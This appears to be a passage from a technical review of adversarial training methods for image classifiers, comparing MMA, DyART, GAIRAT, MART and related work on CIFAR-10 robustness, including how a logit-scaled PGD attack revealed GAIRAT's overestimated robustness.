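Training with a fixed budget can reduce the margin of an image that is already vulnerable. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 − 5t after the attacker has moved a distance t, so the lead reaches zero at a margin of 0.2. With a training budget of 0.5, the network trains on a point where the lead is −1.5. An update that changes the lead to 0.5 − 3t raises it to −1 at that point but reduces the margin to about 0.17. Training at t = 0.2 would have avoided this, because raising the lead at the boundary moves the boundary outwards.

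*MMA Training* tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. By the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% with individual budgets capped at 3. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at several L-infinity budgets, in brightness steps out of 255. The attacker ran PGD ten times on each network and also tried the adversarial examples made for the other networks.

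| Training method | Clean | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed budget, 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Individual budgets helped mainly against large perturbations. At the usual budget of 8, they improved on ordinary adversarial training by less than one percentage point. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images but treats all images alike, was almost six points better at that budget. MMA's clearer advantage is that the developer doesn't have to choose the budget so carefully. Training with a fixed budget of 24 failed, with a clean accuracy of 10.9%, while MMA with a cap of 32 still produced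 a useful network.

### When the boundary moves towards other images

Moving the decision boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial training moves the boundary closer to many already vulnerable images in this way. It proposes DyART, which prioritizes moving the boundary away from the most vulnerable images.

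Suppose two images from different classes lie on a line at −0.2 and 0.3, with the decision boundary at 0, so their margins are 0.2 and 0.3. Moving the boundary to 0.05 makes both margins 0.25, and moving it to −0.1 makes them 0.1 and 0.4. The margins add up to 0.5 in every case, so MMA's objective has the same value at all three positions if both margins are below its cap. A method that gives priority to the smaller margin would move the boundary to 0.05.

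The paper reports that DyART improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet at several perturbation budgets. But Ngnawé and colleagues' tests of DyART and MMA networks suggest that developers who enlarge the margins directly may no longer be able to use the logit margin, which takes little compute, to monitor which inputs are still vulnerable.

### Weighting images by the number of attack steps

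GAIRAT keeps the same budget for every image and changes the weights. During each update, it runs K steps of PGD on an image and counts the steps, κ, at which the network still classifies it correctly. The weight is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ controls how strongly the method favours vulnerable images. The main experiments used λ = 0 and K = 10. For an image that withstands three steps, the expression inside the tanh is 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2. Since tanh 2 is about 0.964, the weight is about 0.982.

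| Steps withstood, κ | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each batch. If a batch contains four images with κ equal to 0, 3, 5 and 10, their final weights are 1.61, 1.58, 0.81 and 0.00007. The last image has almost no influence on the update, since about 22,000 images like it would have the same total weight as the first, which the network misclassifies before any attack.

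The step count is a crude measure of distance to the decision boundary. PGD changed pixel values by 0.007 per step within a limit of 0.031, so it could reach the limit in five steps. Counts above five reflect how long PGD searched within that limit. The boundary is also still poorly formed early in training, so GAIRAT initially weights all images equally, for 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment.

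On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy was 53.8% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was only about one point lower, at 85.5%. These figures are from the end of training, when the ordinary network's robustness had already peaked and declined. At their most robust epochs, the ordinary network scored 52.0% and the GAIRAT network scored 57.8%.

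### Why the gain disappeared

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked such a network with a slightly modified PGD. They multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the loss, which changes only the gradient the attack follows. The table gives robust accuracy at the end of training. The longer attack uses five random starts of 40 steps each.

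| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| PGD, 5 × 40 steps | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logits × 10 | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 5 × 40 steps, logits × 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

The lowest figure in each column is the best estimate of true robust accuracy, so GAIRAT trails the ordinary network by nearly three points instead of leading it by four to seven. This deficit is less certain than GAIRAT's ten-point fall, because the unscaled results come from the GAIRAT paper, and Hitaj and colleagues seem to have used a different copy of the ordinary network for the scaled results. Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, which might have lowered both figures.

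Hitaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that scaling strengthens the gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its length matters only if it rounds to zero. A more likely explanation is the way the cross-entropy combines the wrong classes. Its gradient is

∇J = Σ p_j · (∇f_j − ∇f_y), summed over the wrong classes j

where p_j is the probability of class j. Suppose the correct class leads one wrong class by 0.5 logits and the other eight by 1. The nearest competitor then has only 17% of the total probability of the wrong classes, and PGD mostly follows an average of the directions towards the other eight. After multiplication by 10, the leads are 5 and 10, the competitor's share is 95%, and PGD heads almost straight for the class that is easiest to reach.

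GAIRAT probably creates these small leads because an image's weight falls close to zero once it withstands all ten steps, so training does little to increase its lead further. PGD then fails more often even if the boundary is just as close. Multiplying the logits has the opposite effect on the ordinary network, whose leads are already larger, because it makes the gradient vanish for some images.

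A result in the GAIRAT paper fits this explanation. On a smaller network, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't average over the wrong classes, lowered the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training to around 40%, removing most of GAIRAT's advantage. The paper attributes this result to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

A later version in the same paper, GAIR-RST, adds Carlini-Wagner examples to training. It multiplies the penalty for PGD examples by w and the penalty for Carlini-Wagner examples by 1 − w. These weights add up to 1 for every image, so GAIR-RST no longer gives vulnerable images more weight overall. Instead, it trains mainly on PGD examples for vulnerable images and mainly on Carlini-Wagner examples for the rest. With 500,000 additional training images, GAIR-RST had a robust accuracy of 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with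 59.53% for the method it modified, a difference of 11 test images out of 10,000.

### Extra weight for misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, studied images that a network misclassifies before any attack. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then selected the 13% of training images it still misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. They then retrained the network with one group or the other left unperturbed. Robust accuracy fell sharply when the misclassified images were left unperturbed, but only slightly when the correctly classified ones were. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference, so these images had to be perturbed, but not by a strong attack.

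This is a problem for MMA, which trains on the clean versions of misclassified images. The experiment doesn't test MMA directly, though, because it fixed the group in advance, while MMA checks which images are misclassified at every update.

Wang and colleagues' method, MART, minimises

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x), p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where x′ is the adversarial example, the maximum is over the wrong classes k, and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the last term. The first two terms reward a confident correct answer on the adversarial example. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities change between the clean and perturbed images. Its weight, 1 − p_y(x), is 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, and 0.8 if it gives it 0.2.

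The weight depends only on the network's output for the clean image, so MART doesn't require an estimate of the image's distance to the decision boundary. The weight also changes smoothly as an image goes from misclassified to correctly classified. But it doesn't distinguish an image just across the boundary from a mislabelled one deep inside another class, since both can have a low probability for their given label.

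In the comparison that included GAIR-RST, a MART network was 56.3% accurate under AutoAttack. The method that GAIR-RST modified, which weights all images equally, scored three points higher with the same architecture and the same additional images. Other training settings may have differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MART's weights.

### Hard images and robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training, even as they improve on the training images. This is called robust overfitting. In the GAIRAT experiments, the ordinary network's robustness on test images fell by about five points between its best epoch and its last.

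The GAIRAT paper attributes the decline in robust test accuracy to easy images. As training proceeds, more images withstand the attack, and they outweigh the few that are still vulnerable. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to hard images instead. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack, then adversarially trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest. Robust test accuracy declined with the random images but not with the easiest, and training failed altogether with the hardest.

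They also tracked groups of images of different difficulty while training on the full set. The network fitted the easy images first. Later, its loss fell fastest on the hard images, and robust test error rose at the same time. Together, this timing and the subset experiment make a good case that the hard images caused the overfitting, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Their theory for logistic regression also supports this explanation. With adversarial training, the model's direction converges to that of a support vector machine, so the images with the smallest margins, which are also the hardest, determine the boundary. They prove that training on harder images widens the gap between training and test performance, and that larger perturbation budgets make this worse.

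Liu and colleagues' explanation is better supported, because GAIRAT's evidence that reweighting reduces overfitting came from PGD, the attack that overestimates GAIRAT's robustness. Their explanation doesn't imply that images near the boundary are useless, since an image can have a high loss without being near it. Adding harder images to the easy ones improved robustness, provided that training stopped early.

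Other methods reduce the influence of hard images. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one, SAT, that adjusts each image's label every epoch so that the network doesn't learn erroneous features. Xu and colleagues mention that friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after it succeeds, so the most vulnerable images get weaker perturbations. In the GAIRAT paper's tests, friendly adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2%, but robust accuracy under the longer PGD attack fell from 51.3% to 46.1%.

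### Retraining on potential adversarial samples

Nazemi and Fieguth suggest two defences at the end of their paper, but test neither. The first is to add adversarial examples to the training set and retrain. They worry that this would protect only against the attacks used to make the examples, so they also suggest combining several classifiers into an ensemble that focuses on the potential adversarial samples.

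The procedure selects test images, and retraining on those would make the test set useless for measuring the result. A developer would have to select training images instead. The procedure would also miss many vulnerable images, as it did on CIFAR-10.

Retraining also moves the boundary, so a selection made once would soon be out of date. This is why GAIRAT counts the attack steps again at every update. Selecting the support vectors again after each change would turn the proposal into adversarial training on part of the data. That could save computation while slightly reducing robustness, as Raina and Gales found.

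The ensemble is harder to judge. *MMA Training* tested an ensemble of networks trained with different fixed budgets, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 46.95%, compared with 46.47% for the network trained at that budget alone. The paper cautions that its attack on the ensemble may have been too weak, so the true gain could be smaller. These networks also didn't specialise in particular images. AdaBoost, an older method, comes closer to that by focusing each new classifier on examples the earlier ones misclassified. Applied to adversarial training, it would risk the overfitting that Liu and colleagues observed with their hardest images.

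To test the proposal fairly, a developer would train networks on three equally large sets of images, one chosen by support vectors, one by logit margin and one at random. The developer would stop each run at its best validation epoch and compare the networks under AutoAttack. Asante and colleagues' mixed results compare only logit margin with random selection.
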